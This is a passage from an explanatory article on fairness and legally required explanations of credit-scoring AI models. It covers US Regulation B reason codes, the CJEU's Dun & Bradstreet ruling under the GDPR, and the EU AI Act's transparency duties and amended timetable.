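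The lender could instead limit the difference in refusal rates during training. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat and, as the arrest example shows, can worsen another measure of fairness. Measuring the difference also requires data on who belongs to which group. The 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act makes this easier. It further allows the processing of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

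### What the law requires

The main legal duties to explain credit decisions or high-risk AI systems in the United States and the EU specify what an affected person or a user must be able to learn. They leave the choice of model open, so the model need not be interpretable by design.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score on its own system. But lenders can decide how to select the reasons, and according to the official commentary they need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Naming a factor, such as "length of residence", can be enough.

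An opaque model with a good post-hoc method might satisfy this rule, but the lender would have to make sure that the reasons given were the real ones. That is easier with a region-based model, if the lender also considers the gate. For example, a loan applicant might have r = 3 and a credit history of just under three years. In the short-history region, each year of history raises the logit, so a list of contributions would show history as counting in the applicant's favour. But the short history placed the applicant under the stricter rule, so it belongs among the reasons for refusal.

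The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to explain to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

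The court also held that handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, adds that a detailed description of every step isn't enough either. A lender could therefore publish its entire decision tree and still not have explained its decision adequately. Exact counterfactuals are easier to find for a region-based model, but a lender can also calculate them for an opaque one.

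A company can no longer withhold information simply by claiming that it is a trade secret. It must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests of both sides. This rule may matter more for readable models, because a competitor could learn most of the thresholds in a small tree from a few exact counterfactuals.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use high-risk systems, includes credit scoring among the uses covered.

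The 2026 amendment postponed many of these duties. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These uses include credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirements apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in products that other EU laws already regulate, which can include medical devices.

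The timetable doesn't postpone Article 86, so it appears to apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. However, the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. A refused borrower may therefore find it hard to rely on Article 86 before then, while the GDPR right is already available.

In criminal justice, the Act also bans systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers such systems even if they are easy to interpret.
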